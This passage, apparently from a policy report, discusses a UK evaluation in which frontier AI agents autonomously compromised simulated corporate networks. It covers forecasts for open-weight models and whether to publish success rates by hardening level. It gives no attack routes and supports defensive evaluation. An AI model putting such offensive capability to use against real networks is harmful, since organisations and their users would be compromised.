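The NCSC treated the Zero Energy result as a reason for organisations to redo their risk assessments. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh argues that progress in frontier models has changed the calculation for every organisation. According to Help Net Security, he concludes that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. He also concludes that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security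 practices the agency commonly sees. Open-weight models with comparable abilities, he adds, will probably appear during 2027.

He said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says the public model has stricter protection against high-risk requests than the version AISI tested.

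The evidence does not support an estimate more precise than "some share". Zero Energy gives one success rate, for an agent that started inside one network. Without data on how often agents gain access, how defenders respond and how hardening varies across networks, the share could be 2% or 40%. The caution about security teams is equally uncertain, because the ability it concerns has not been tested.

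The forecast for open-weight models rests on a measured lag of four to six months behind closed models. Adding that to GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 gives January to March 2027. The Decoder reports a lag of about seven months on The Last Ones, which gives April. But when AISI measured the lag, the open model with the best results, GLM-5.2, had only matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. Open models had yet to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026 and whose abilities AISI counts among the largest jumps it has seen. That jump might take them longer than the earlier, smaller steps, so the forecast is the broader "during 2027".

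Haigh acknowledges that none of the agency's practical advice is new. Tiering falls under the agency's advice on protecting administrator accounts. Comparing results across hardening levels could make the advice more specific by showing which measures still hinder a current model, and by how much.

### What published results tell attackers

Publishing results by hardening level can also help attackers. If success rates drop sharply once credential protection is added, an intruder learns to look first for machines without it. If only one of two models succeeds at level 3, the intruder learns which to use. Descriptions of successful routes would be even more dangerous, since they could help people who would never have found those routes themselves.

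Attackers can get much of this information themselves. A criminal group with a few thousand dollars and a copy of Windows Server can run its own trials, but most small companies can't. Secrecy would therefore tend to keep the results from defenders for longer than from the most capable attackers. Secrecy would work better against less capable attackers, who are also the most likely to benefit from a cheap open-weight model.

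In the earlier weighted example, suppose publication helps attackers choose their methods better and so raises the older model's success rate by five points at every hardening level. To offset that, 12.5% of all organisations, a quarter of the low group, would have to move from low to middle hardening. That is a lot to expect from a publication, given how long companies have ignored similar advice. Moves from low to middle could not offset the same rise for the newer model, because each move lowers its success rate against that organisation by only five points, and only half of all organisations are in the low group. About 14% of all organisations would have to move from low to high hardening instead.

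Publication has a better balance of benefit to risk if evaluators release the success rates, costs and level definitions but withhold the attack routes. Companies need the rates to choose controls, while the routes are mainly useful to software vendors, builders of other ranges and attackers. Evaluators can share the routes privately with vendors first. At level 4, where a success may depend on an unpatched flaw, publication should wait until the flaw is fixed.
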